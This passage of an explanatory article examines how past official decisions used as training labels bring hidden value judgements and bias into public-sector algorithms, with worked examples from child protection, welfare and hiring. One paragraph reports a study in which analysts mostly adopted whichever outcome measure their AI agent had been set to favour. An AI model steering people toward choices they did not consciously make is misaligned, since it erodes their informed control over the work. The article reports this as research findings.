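# Do past decisions used as training labels carry hidden values into public-sector algorithms?

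## How a past case decision becomes a training label

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions about people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how public agencies use such systems in child protection, benefit fraud detection, help for homeless people and employment support. The best-known examples include the hotline screening tool of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and the models Dutch authorities have used to pick welfare recipients for checks. Most of these systems advise an official, who still makes the decision.

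Many public-sector algorithms use machine learning. Developers give a computer the agency's past cases, each with an answer attached, called the training label, and the computer finds patterns that went with that answer rather than following rules written by hand. The label often records an official's decision or conclusion, such as that a child should leave home or that a claimant had committed fraud. Critics object that a model built this way turns old norms and prejudices into policy that nobody voted on. How far this objection holds depends on what the label records, and a single case file can supply several quite different labels.

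### Learning from examples

The technique is supervised learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, explains it with a spam filter. People mark e-mails as spam or not spam. The computer finds which characteristics, such as certain phrases or sending addresses, correlate with each mark, and these correlations make up the model. The model then predicts whether an unmarked e-mail is spam.

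The characteristics are the features and the marks are the labels. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, describe the usual features in child protection: family demographics, generally without race, and the agency's own records of earlier reports. Some models add data on crime, public health or public benefits. If X stands for the features and Y for a label that is either 1 or 0, the model estimates

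R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is roughly how often the label was 1 among past cases that looked like x. The agency can then set a decision threshold, a level of R(x) above which it acts. The threshold determines how many families get a visit. The label determines what the score is a score of.

### One hotline report, followed to the end

In an invented case, a teacher phones a county child-abuse hotline in the United States about Leo, who is six. He has come to school hungry for a week and has given two different explanations for a bruise on his arm. The hotline worker looks up the family and finds one report from three years ago. The records also show that Leo's mother is 24 and receives food assistance. This is all the agency knows when it has to make its first decision, so these facts are the features.

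The hotline call itself could already serve as a label. Stapleton and colleagues note that a few agencies are starting to use models to offer services to families before anyone has reported them, and such a model could be trained on whether someone called the hotline about a child before, say, age seven.

Next the worker screens the call in, which means choosing to investigate it. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2022* says calls are usually screened out because they contain no allegation of abuse or neglect, give too little information to act on, or belong with another agency. American agencies received 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor (2026). The screening decision becomes the second possible label in Leo's file.

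A caseworker visits the home twice, talks to Leo, his mother and the school nurse, and opens the case for family services. After five weeks she concludes that the evidence supports neglect but not physical abuse, and she records the neglect allegation as substantiated. According to Child Trends (2026), a research organisation, agencies found only 16 percent of investigated children, or 530,622, to be victims in 2024. This figure counts agencies' conclusions, because the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines a child victim in its statistics as a child for whom the state determined that at least one allegation was "substantiated or indicated", the terms states use when they uphold an allegation.

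In May a judge orders Leo into foster care, which 167,730 American children entered that year. No hospital admits him with an injury over the next two years, so the last entry in his file is 0. If a hospital had admitted him with a broken arm, the last entry would be 1.

### Decision, finding and outcome labels

A decision label records what an official or a court decided, either at the stage of the case where the model is used or at a later one. Leo's file contains three possible labels: the decision to screen in, the decision to open the case for services and the court order. The stage matters because a hotline model that learns from past screening decisions imitates hotline workers, while one that learns from court orders estimates on the day of the call what a judge will do months later. Real hotline tools tend to predict later events. According to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation,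 and Fairness* (2019), jurisdictions in California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania were building or introducing tools that learn to predict adverse results such as a new referral to the hotline or placement in foster care.

A finding label records what an official concluded after investigating, such as the caseworker's entry of "substantiated". The entry is supposed to be a description of the facts rather than a choice of action, but it still depends on how she read the evidence and where she draws the line between poverty and neglect.

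An outcome label records an event outside the agency's control, such as a hospital admission for injury. A repeat call to the hotline is also an outcome label, because the agency does not decide who calls, although the call records a caller's suspicion. Outcome labels therefore still reflect human judgement, but it is the judgement of people outside the agency.

Four invented files show how much hangs on the choice.

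| Child | Earlier report on the family? | Screened in? | Allegation upheld? | In foster care within two years? | Hospital admission for injury within two years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sam | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zoe | No | No | No investigation | No | Yes |

Suppose the computer may use only one feature, the earlier report. With the screening decision as the label, it learns a rate of 100 percent for families with an earlier report and 50 percent for families without one. With the finding as the label, the rates are 100 and zero percent, and Zoe drops out because nobody investigated her case. With foster care, they are 50 and zero percent. An earlier report raises the score with each of these three labels, but lowers it with the hospital admission, where the rates are zero and 100 percent. The developer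 has changed only the column used as the label, and the files are the same. Real data never split this neatly, and a county would train on many thousands of cases with many more features, but the scores would still depend on which column the developer chose.

A record used as a label can also become a feature later. If a neighbour phones about Leo's baby sister in three years, the finding that was the label for Leo's report becomes a feature of hers, "earlier finding on the family". Past decisions therefore reach a model as both labels and features. Deleting a feature, as developers commonly do with race, does not change the label.

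### What the agency wants to know, and what it has

When a call comes in about Leo, the county wants to know whether he will come to harm, but no column in the table records that. Researchers who study measurement call such a quantity a construct, and they call a recorded quantity used in its place a proxy label. Every label in Leo's file is a proxy for harm. Even hospital admission is a proxy, because a hungry child may never be taken to a hospital, while a well-kept child may be admitted after falling off a swing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) calls the mismatch between construct and proxy the "construct gap". One source of this gap is that a human decision often comes between the construct and the recorded result.

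The construct a label is meant to measure may have more than one part. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out that in screening, officials may want to reduce both immediate danger and the long-term risk of neglect. A label that tracks one can miss the other.

Welfare fraud raises a similar difficulty, because fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish from a claim form. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions therefore used a proxy, whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which lumps deliberate fraud together with honest mistakes. Coston (2026), who gives this example in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, writes Y* for the construct and Y for the recorded label. Training fits the model's scores, R(x), to Y, and the routine accuracy test compares those scores with more of Y. A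 county that tests its foster-care model on last year's cases therefore learns how well the model predicts foster care. The model can do very well on this test even if its scores are a poor measure of harm, and Coston warns that standard evaluations risk approving such models.

### Target variables and class labels

The worry about labels has a well-known source in American discrimination law. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014; final version in the *California Law Review*, 2016), Barocas and Selbst argued that flawed data can let algorithms "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers". They wrote mainly about employers. Their analysis starts from the target variable, which is what the developer is looking for, and class labels, which divide that variable's possible values into mutually exclusive categories.

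This causes little trouble for spam, because people roughly agree on what counts as spam, but there is no such agreement on what makes a good employee. Zuiderveen Borgesius, who sets out their account, imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their colleagues in every other respect.

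The hotline model is built the same way. Its target variable might be "serious risk to the child", with the class labels "in foster care within two years" and "not in foster care within two years". Someone chose foster care rather than injury as the event to count, chose two years rather than six months as the period, and let a weekend's emergency placement count the same as a childhood in care.

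The training examples can also carry bias. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that if an employer has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges, a computer that learns from those rejections can learn to do the same. Such a computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". In the 1980s, a British medical school used admission files from earlier years to build a program for sorting applications. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

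A poorly chosen target and unreliable labels need different fixes. Neglect is a sensible target for a county to predict, but the labels may be inconsistent because one office may uphold an allegation on evidence that another would dismiss. Records of court orders may be accurate to the day, but placement in foster care may still be a poor proxy for harm.

The choice of target also matters more than it would in a system of hand-written rules. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan observe that officials who draft rules argue about which criteria should matter and how much. With a predictive model, the data determine most of the weights, so the argument is largely about the target. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish models that copy past human decisions from models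 that predict some result of interest, but add that many of the second kind are copying "in disguise". When nobody can observe the target directly, a person has to judge whether each past case was an example of it, which is close to how a finding label is made.

### Why agencies use their own decisions

The simplest reason developers use past decisions as training labels is that the records already exist. Liu and colleagues observe that institutions collect most of their data to run their ongoing activities, not for later prediction. Health systems hold billing records, for example, so developers have predicted patients' costs when the question was how ill they were. In American child protection, the key change came in 1995, when the federal government began funding automated case-management systems for the states and required participating states to report to national databases. In *A Human-Centered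 Review of the Algorithms*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) call these systems the foundation of later risk-assessment tools. They reviewed 50 publications on child welfare algorithms and found a steep rise in regression models after 1995. In 28 of the 50, the predicted outcome was the risk of future maltreatment.

Court orders are also cheaper to use as labels than outcomes in the home. A court order is already in the database, with a date and a case number. To learn what happened in several thousand homes over two years, a county would have to ask the families, and parents under suspicion have good reason to answer carefully. Developers usually settle on a target for which data are easy to get, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call a "target of convenience."

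Agencies also have a better reason than convenience to use caseworkers' findings as labels. Much of what child protection exists to prevent happens in private and leaves no other record. Chronic neglect in particular may never cause an injury that a hospital would code. A caseworker who has spent five weeks with a family knows things that no admissions register contains, and for some constructs her conclusion may be the best measurement available. An agency that discards finding labels because they are subjective could end up with an objective outcome label that is mostly irrelevant to the harm it is trying to prevent.

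Officials do not always choose the label themselves. Analysts increasingly hand parts of the modelling to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a study by the AI company Anthropic in which researchers randomly assigned each expert analyst's AI agent an outcome measure to favour, and 92 percent of the analysts selected the measure their agent favoured. An agency that asks an AI agent for a risk score without specifying which risk may get a label that none of its staff consciously chose.

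## What it means for a label to contain a value judgement

Two counties could choose the same training label, such as the decision to open a case for services, and still get very different models because their officials assigned it differently. Part of the difference might come from prejudice, carelessness or gaps in the records. Another part might come from what the officials cared about, such as how far they would go to avoid missing an injury. The complaint that algorithms turn old norms into policy is about this second part, though critics often call both parts bias.

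### Four problems that go by the name of bias

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) starts with a simple example, measuring a person's height. A ruler held at a slight angle reads too high one day and too low the next, but the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their heights, but men do it more often and by more, so collecting more profiles does not remove the error. Someone also has to decide whether shoes count, and whether standing height is the right measure for a person who uses a wheelchair.

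Random inconsistency in case files makes the pattern a model learns less clear, but does not bias it against any particular group. For example, a caseworker might uphold an allegation on Monday that they would have dismissed on the same evidence on Friday. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* found that doctors in both Germany and the United States struggle to apply the threshold for reporting suspected abuse consistently.

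Like the errors in the dating profiles, label bias has a direction and differs between groups. Caseworkers might read an empty fridge as neglect in one family and as a bad week in another whose background resembles their own. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out that many methods for coping with faulty labels assume random errors, which rules out prejudices the labellers share. A colleague who shares the prejudice would repeat the mistake when giving a second opinion.

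A proxy can fail to match its construct even when the records are perfect. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. As Jacobs and Wallach note, that definition counts false arrests and misses every crime that leads to no arrest. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend looking for such gaps with the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment devised by Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy with perfect accuracy and ask what would still be worrying. For a hotline model trained on foster-care placements, the gap between placement and harm would remain. Guerdan and colleagues call this problem outcome measurement error. They list four other sources of bias in labels, all of which arise only where the decision can affect the outcome.

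An official can make a value judgement without making an error. She can estimate the danger to Leo, the six-year-old in the hotline example, accurately, treat all families alike, and decide consistently from day to day. She still has to decide how many needless investigations one prevented injury is worth, and an equally careful colleague may decide differently. No further measurement would prove either wrong. Jacobs and Wallach similarly distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed construct from disputes about how to understand the construct itself, which they call "debates about values".

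Value judgements, label bias, inconsistency and mismatch can overlap. An official who demands more proof before intervening in a rich family than in a poor one has made a value judgement, and it produces label bias. But the problems need different remedies. Averaging the views of several caseworkers reduces inconsistency, and better records can narrow a mismatch, but neither can determine how much weight a county should give to a missed injury.

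### How a decision stores a value

Suppose an official believes that a child will come to serious harm with probability p unless the official intervenes. If she intervenes and the child was safe all along (a false positive), the family has gone through a needless intervention. Let C_FP be how much worse this is, financially or otherwise, than leaving the family alone. If she leaves the family alone and the child is hurt (a false negative), let C_FN be how much worse that is, in the same sense, than intervening.

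Intervening is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. An official who wants the lower expected cost intervenes when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which is the same as saying that she intervenes when p is greater than

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule for computer predictions, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold t in this form. If both mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5. Doctors follow the same logic without using the formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before they start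 chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

Few caseworkers calculate anything like this, but the formula shows what weights a consistent pattern of decisions implies. For example, two invented offices both estimate risk perfectly but weigh errors differently. Office A treats a missed harm as nine times as bad as a needless intervention, so its threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. Office B treats it as four times as bad, which gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20.

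Suppose each office assesses a family with a risk of 0.15. In office A, intervening has an expected loss of 0.85 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, so the official intervenes. In office B, doing nothing has an expected loss of only 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, so the official leaves the family alone. A developer then trains a model on equal numbers of such cases from both offices, without including the office as an input.

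| Family's risk | Label in office A | Label in office B | Score from the pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Do not act | Do not act | 0 |
| 0.15 | Act | Do not act | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Act | Act | 1 |

The model gives the family a score of 0.5, more than three times its real risk. Office A would always act on such a family and office B never would, so the score matches neither office's policy. A family with a risk of 0.25 gets a score of 1, although three out of four such children would have been safe.

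The agency still has to choose a cut-off for the score. If it acts on every score above 0.4, it applies office A's policy to the whole county, and if it acts only above 0.6, it applies office B's. This seemingly technical choice is therefore a choice between two views of how bad it is to miss a harm. The effect of a cut-off also depends on the mix of cases. If three quarters of the files had come from office A, the family would score 0.75, and an agency using the 0.6 cut-off would apply office A's policy.

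If an analyst knew each family's risk, she could see that office A starts acting at 0.10 and work back to weights of nine to one. But the files don't record the risk, so she can't recover the weights from the labels alone. When an official acts on a family whose risk was 0.15, he may have had a low threshold, or he may have had a high one and thought the risk was 0.30. A label of "act" or "do not act" combines the official's level of concern with his threshold for action. *Concerns of Parental Substance Abuse and Mental Health Problems* relies on a theory of child protection decisions that separates the two and holds that the threshold depends partly on the decision-maker's views and experience.

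It is uncertain how much real offices differ. *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making*, a review of research on neglect decisions, found that most evidence on how differences between workers affect their decisions comes from hypothetical cases.

### Asking for facts and asking for judgements

An agency could try to keep value judgements out of its labels by collecting only facts and letting a written rule supply the values. Workers would record whether a home has food, heating and a working toilet, for example, and a computer would apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly if someone has broken the rule.

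The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code banned three features. The pet policy banned dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*. Each code came with 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 people recruited online labelled every item in each version of the task. In the descriptive version, people marked which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any marked feature as a violation. In the normative version, people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it and then ticked their reasons.

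People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, although the two versions should logically agree. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The share of items on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5 percent for comments to 37.8 percent for meals, and was 63 percent among meals whose features people already disagreed about. The gap remained when the researchers told the descriptive group what the facts were for, such as deciding whether an outfit suited an office.

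Models trained on factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's direct judgements than models trained on those judgements, and they more often flagged a violation where people had seen none. This reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding at least half of the training data.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest a reason that fits the threshold formula. Wrongly finding a violation may harm a dog's owner, whereas a factual error only misdescribes the dog. If people describing a dog think wrongly marking a feature is as bad as missing one, they mark it once they are more than 50 percent sure. If people judging violations think a wrongful finding is twice as bad as a missed one, they wait until they are 67 percent sure before finding a violation. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiment did not measure how people weighed the errors.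 The purpose of a rule may also matter. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that a rule's purpose, as well as its wording, affects whether language models and people judge that someone has broken it. A person who never sees the rule cannot take its purpose into account.

The result matters to a public agency whichever kind of label it uses. If it trains a model on factual labels and treats every positive as grounds for action, the model may be harsher than the agency's own officials, who let close calls go. If it treats old decisions as a record of the facts, it may underestimate how often the relevant facts were present. The error could run the other way in child protection. Officials who fear missing an injury more than making a needless visit will act on weak evidence, so their decisions will overstate how many children were in danger. In either case,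 the two kinds of label are not interchangeable, and the direction of the error depends on which mistake people fear more.

Labels from real findings probably fall somewhere between the two versions of the task, because a caseworker who upholds an allegation knows what the entry can lead to. Balagopalan and colleagues add that officials give reasons for many administrative decisions only if somebody challenges them, so the files may not show which kind of question the official was answering.

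Later work suggests that labels can shift even when the question put to people doesn't change from one about facts to one about rules. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for marking hate speech and offensive language, then trained a language model on each set of answers. The share of posts that people marked differed considerably between versions, and so did the models' predictions. Neither experiment involved public officials or real cases, and Balagopalan and colleagues call for tests with experts.

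### What makes a value hidden

A value judgement in a label is hidden when someone who has the case files, the model and its scores still cannot work out how much weight the officials gave each consideration, or cannot tell that they weighed any. This can happen when the officials' reasons are missing, when the data combines decisions from different offices, or when the score has a misleading name.

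*We Would Never Write That Down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how reasons go missing at a job centre in the Copenhagen region. Over seven months, the researchers observed and interviewed seven caseworkers, who had to place unemployed people in one of two legal categories. People in group 2.2 are "ready to work" and must apply for jobs (at least two a week, according to the caseworkers) or temporarily lose their benefits. People in group 2.3 face other problems and first need help such as training.

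Many people fitted neither group, so the caseworkers made up finer categories. A "light" 2.2 could work, while a "heavy" 2.2 had problems that made a job unlikely. One man had been out of work for eight years but stayed in group 2.2 because he lacked the documents to move to another group. Another client, whom the researchers call Lene, struggled just to get up in the morning. Her caseworker thought a sanction would break her, and so asked her for two applications in two weeks rather than four and did not report her. This was a value judgement, and the caseworker knew it went against the letter of the law. The formal categories did not distinguish Lene from other clients in group 2.2.

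The caseworkers had decent reasons for keeping such things out of the files. Clients have a right to read what officials write about them, and might be hurt to read that they are "heavy". A written label can also stick to people after they have changed. But these omissions cause a serious problem for a model. Computer scientists on the same project, who were trying to predict long-term unemployment from these records, found that the most common recorded reasons for leaving a group were "other" and "change to other match group". A model trained on the formal categories would therefore learn from people whom caseworkers thought able to work and people whom they thought unfit, all under the same label.

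A study of seven caseworkers in one job centre cannot show how common this is. The caseworkers also knew an AI tool was coming, which may have made them warier of writing things down. But officials in any agency that lets clients read their files have similar reasons to be careful about what they write.

Pooling data from different offices can hide their value judgements. If a developer merges the files from offices A and B and deletes the column that records the office, each office's weights are hidden, even if both offices had published them. If the column stays in, the model can learn a separate rule for each office, and anyone who compares its scores for the same family in each office will see the disagreement.

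A score's name affects whether anyone looks for the value judgement behind it. If a county calls its output "probability that an official would open this case", its staff have a reason to ask which officials, and when. If it calls the same number a "neglect risk score", a supervisor will naturally take it for a fact about the family. Guerdan and colleagues argue that every predictive model of this kind rests on assumptions about how the recorded label relates to what people want to know, and that developers often leave these assumptions unstated. Naming the score after what people want to know makes the assumptions even harder to notice, because the name implies that the label measures it.

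### Three hard cases

Consider a benefit that goes to every household with an income below a fixed limit. The label "eligible" contains a value judgement, since someone decided that a household just under the limit deserves help and one just over it does not. But that judgement isn't hidden, because the limit is set out in the law and officials have no room to apply their own weights. Problems in such schemes are more likely to come from measurement. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, measured income over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose support. A model trained on those decisions would learn to treat some people as better off than they were, because their recorded income didn't match their real income, not because of a concealed view about who deserves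 help.

A random audit is harder to classify. Suppose a welfare agency picks 500 claims at random and investigates them all. Officials' suspicions then don't determine whose claims get checked, which removes an important source of bias. But each investigator still has to decide whether a wrong figure was fraud or an honest mistake, and how sure to be before writing "fraud". By the threshold formula, an investigator who waits until she is 90 percent sure treats a false accusation as nine times as bad as a missed fraud, while one who only needs to be more than 50 percent sure treats them as equally bad. If the agency publishes one standard of proof and its investigators follow it, the value judgement in the labels is public. If each investigator uses a private standard, that judgement stays hidden, even though random selection removed bias from the choice of cases.

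A value that was public when a decision was made can become hidden later. For example, officials might once have stopped a person's benefit after one missed appointment, until parliament changed the law to require three. The value in the old law was public, parliament had voted for it, and the reasons may be on file. But if a developer trains a model on cases from both periods and leaves out the dates, a person with two missed appointments gets a score somewhere between 0 and 1, depending on how many old files are in the data, so the old law still influences decisions after parliament voted to end it.

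Not every legal change has this effect. The job centre's groups 2.2 and 2.3 recently became 6.2 and 6.3 because the relevant provisions moved to another section of the law, and a developer can simply match the old numbers to the new ones. But Denmark had earlier reduced its categories of unemployed benefit recipient from five to two. Anyone who wants to use the older files has to decide which new group each old category belongs in, which adds a judgement that no caseworker or legislator made.

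### If every label involves a value, is the charge empty?

A sceptic could reply that none of this is specific to public-sector algorithms. Even measuring height requires deciding whether people keep their shoes on. Jacobs and Wallach accept that values play a part throughout measurement, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable. If every label involves some value judgement, an agency can't act on the mere fact that a particular label does.

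The sceptic is right that "this label contains a value judgement" is true of nearly everything in a case file and is not in itself a criticism. It becomes one when the judgement is hidden and a different, equally reasonable judgement would have changed many of the labels. To check whether the judgement is hidden, an agency can look for recorded reasons, separate the labels by office and check what the score is called. It can also count how many cases would be labelled differently. Offices A and B disagree only about families whose risk lies between 0.10 and 0.20. If 10 families in 1,000 fall in that range, the county can safely ignore the difference, but if 300 do, the choice of weights matters a great deal. The share of labels affected also varied widely between settings in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, where the wording of the question significantly changed the labels for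 about one comment in 30 but more than one meal in three.

It also matters whether people disagree about the value. Hardly anyone minds whether a clinic measures height with shoes on, as long as it is consistent. But *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019) argues that few, if any, areas of social policy have less consensus than child protection, because people disagree about the role of the state in family life, about culture and about what children need. When an agency settles such a dispute through its choice of training data, the families concerned have no obvious way to object. Jacobs and Wallach similarly want people to argue openly about the values in competing definitions of fairness instead of leaving them hidden in mathematics.

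A value may be a good one even if it is hidden and consequential. Office A may be right that a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, and the Danish caseworker may have been right to spare Lene. A critic who finds such a judgement in the training data has shown that the agency owes the public an explanation, but still has to argue that different weights would be better.

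## When a model inherits the bias of past decisions, and when it does not

Critics often shorten the case against training on past decisions to "bias in, bias out". The full argument is that officials' past decisions were biased against some group, the training labels record those decisions, and a model reproduces its labels, so the model is biased against the same group. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, trace the phrase to Barocas and Selbst and to the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, and call it "folk wisdom". They show that it holds for some models, but that in others the bias reverses.

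The claim that past decisions were biased also needs evidence. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, repeats a familiar warning from labour economics that a difference in hiring rates does not by itself prove discrimination. The same applies to differences in how often an agency investigates two groups. The evidence of bias was unusually good, however, at one London medical school.

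### A program that copied an admissions panel

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, began writing a program to do the initial screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected three quarters of applicants at this stage, without an interview, and made offers to about 70 percent of those it interviewed. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped a program would be more consistent than his colleagues. He studied how they graded applications and adjusted his rules until, in 1979, the program's grades had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with theirs. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. Although Franglen wrote the rules himself rather than having a computer learn them, he still fitted them to past decisions.

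The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer at the school, recalls coming across an administrator entering applications in November 1986. Collier asked him to enter a candidate as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19, low enough for an interview. When the same candidate was entered as a non-white woman, the score was 37, which meant rejection. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act.

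The Commission's inquiry found that an applicant could lose 15 points just for having a non-European name, and that women lost three on average, as IEEE Spectrum reports. Together these make 18 points, the same gap Collier had seen on the screen. *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), estimated that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), a written answer in the British parliament, dates the inquiry's report to February 25, 1988 and adds that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The school later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

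This case fits "bias in, bias out" at every step. The panel was biased, Franglen fitted the program to the panel's grades, and the program reproduced them closely. As Lowry and Macpherson put it, the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system.

That bias was not unique to St George's, which had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12 percent of its students had non-European names, against 5 percent at the Westminster. Collier writes that the administrator at the computer raised concerns about the program in 1984, but his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains that the school did not recognise the problem partly because many of the affected applicants got good exam results and entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places. Clearing accounted for 37 percent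 of non-white entrants, compared with 11 percent of white entrants. Applicants from ethnic minorities remained at a disadvantage with human selectors after St George's scrapped its program. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990 and found that ethnic minority applicants were still 1.46 times less likely to get in, after adjustment for qualifications and other differences.

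### When prejudice decides who gets investigated

Franglen's program imitated past decisions, but many public agencies train their models on what investigators found, such as whether a claimant had broken the rules. Prejudice then enters the data through the choice of which cases to investigate, because a case that nobody investigated has no label. Researchers call labels that exist only for investigated cases "selective labels."

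An invented benefits agency has 1,000 claimants in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, half the people have a 0.6 chance of having broken the rules and half have a 0.2 chance, so the true rate is 0.4 in both groups. An official who talks to the claimants can tell the riskier half from the safer half, but the database records only which group each person belongs to. The official investigates only the riskier half of group A but everyone in group B, and she always reaches the right answer.

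In group A she carries out 500 investigations and finds 300 violations. In group B she carries out 1,000 and finds 400. A developer could train three different models.

| What the model predicts | Cases in the training data | Score for group A | Score for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation | Investigated cases only | 300 / 500 = 0.6 | 400 / 1,000 = 0.4 |
| The decision to investigate | All cases | 500 / 1,000 = 0.5 | 1,000 / 1,000 = 1.0 |
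| A violation, with every uninvestigated case counted as zero | All cases | 300 / 1,000 = 0.3 | 400 / 1,000 = 0.4 |

The model that predicts decisions makes group B look twice as risky as group A. Counting uninvestigated cases as zero also makes group B look worse, though by less. A developer might do this without meaning any harm. Zoe, one of the four children in the hotline example, had no finding because nobody investigated her case, and entering a 0 is an easy way to keep her in the data. But the model is then trained as if someone had investigated and found nothing. The model trained only on investigated cases reverses the ranking and scores group B, the group the official was prejudiced against, as safer.

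If the official had treated group B as she treated group A, group B's scores would have matched group A's in every row. Her prejudice therefore lowered group B's score from 0.6 to 0.4 in the model of findings, but raised it from 0.5 to 1.0 in the model of decisions and from 0.3 to 0.4 in the model with the added zeros.

Rambachan and Roth prove that this pattern is general. Their setting is a police search. An officer sees some things that end up in the records (x), such as a person's age and the place and time of the stop, and some that do not (u), such as how the person behaved. Let Y be 1 if the person is carrying contraband. The officer searches people in most groups when

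P(Y = 1 | x, u, group) ≥ c,

where c is the cost of a search compared with the benefit of finding something. For one group, the officer lowers this threshold to c − τ. The larger τ is, the stronger the prejudice. This is the decision threshold from the previous section, with a different level for different people.

Among people in the targeted group whose records look the same, average risk is fixed, and u puts each person above or below that average. The officer searches those who are far enough above it. As τ grows, this threshold drops and the officer adds people with lower risk, so the average rate of finds among those searched falls or stays the same. A model trained on findings from searches learns that rate, so its scores for the group become more lenient as the rate falls. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. A model inherits the bias if it is trained on search decisions, because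 it learns the share of the group that the officer searched, which can only go up as the threshold drops. It also inherits the bias if it is trained on findings with unsearched people counted as zero, because an extra search can add a find but never remove one.

If the officer is so prejudiced against a group that τ reaches c, the officer searches everyone in it. Unrecorded information then has no effect on who is in the data, so the model's estimate for that group is correct. Its estimate for everyone else is still too high, because the officer searched only those who seemed risky. This is why, in the benefits example, group B's score of 0.4 is correct and group A's score of 0.6 is too high.

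Reversal therefore does not guarantee fairness. An agency that investigated only people with findings scores above 0.5 would select everyone in group A and no one in group B, although the groups are equally risky. Rambachan and Roth claim only that if a rule trained on prejudiced officers' searches is unfair to the targeted group, a rule trained on unprejudiced officers' searches would have been even harsher to that group.

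The same logic applies when prejudice produces fewer labels instead of more. A manager who demands more of Black applicants will hire fewer of them, but those hired will tend to be exceptional in ways their application forms do not show. A model trained on the performance of past employees will then predict high performance for Black applicants, and its predictions will be higher if the manager was more prejudiced.

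Rambachan and Roth also tested their result on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover over four million stops and 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop, such as a suspicious object, as information a model would lack. Using only cases in which police had searched someone, they treated some of the searches as if they had never happened, with a lower bar for searching African Americans than white people. They varied the gap between the two bars, keeping half of the cases as searches each time while the African American share of those searches ranged from 80 to 95 percent. As the gap widened, the model of findings placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more. The researchers created the extra bias themselves, so the exercise demonstrates the mechanism in realistic data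 but does not measure how prejudiced the police were.

### Where the reversal breaks down

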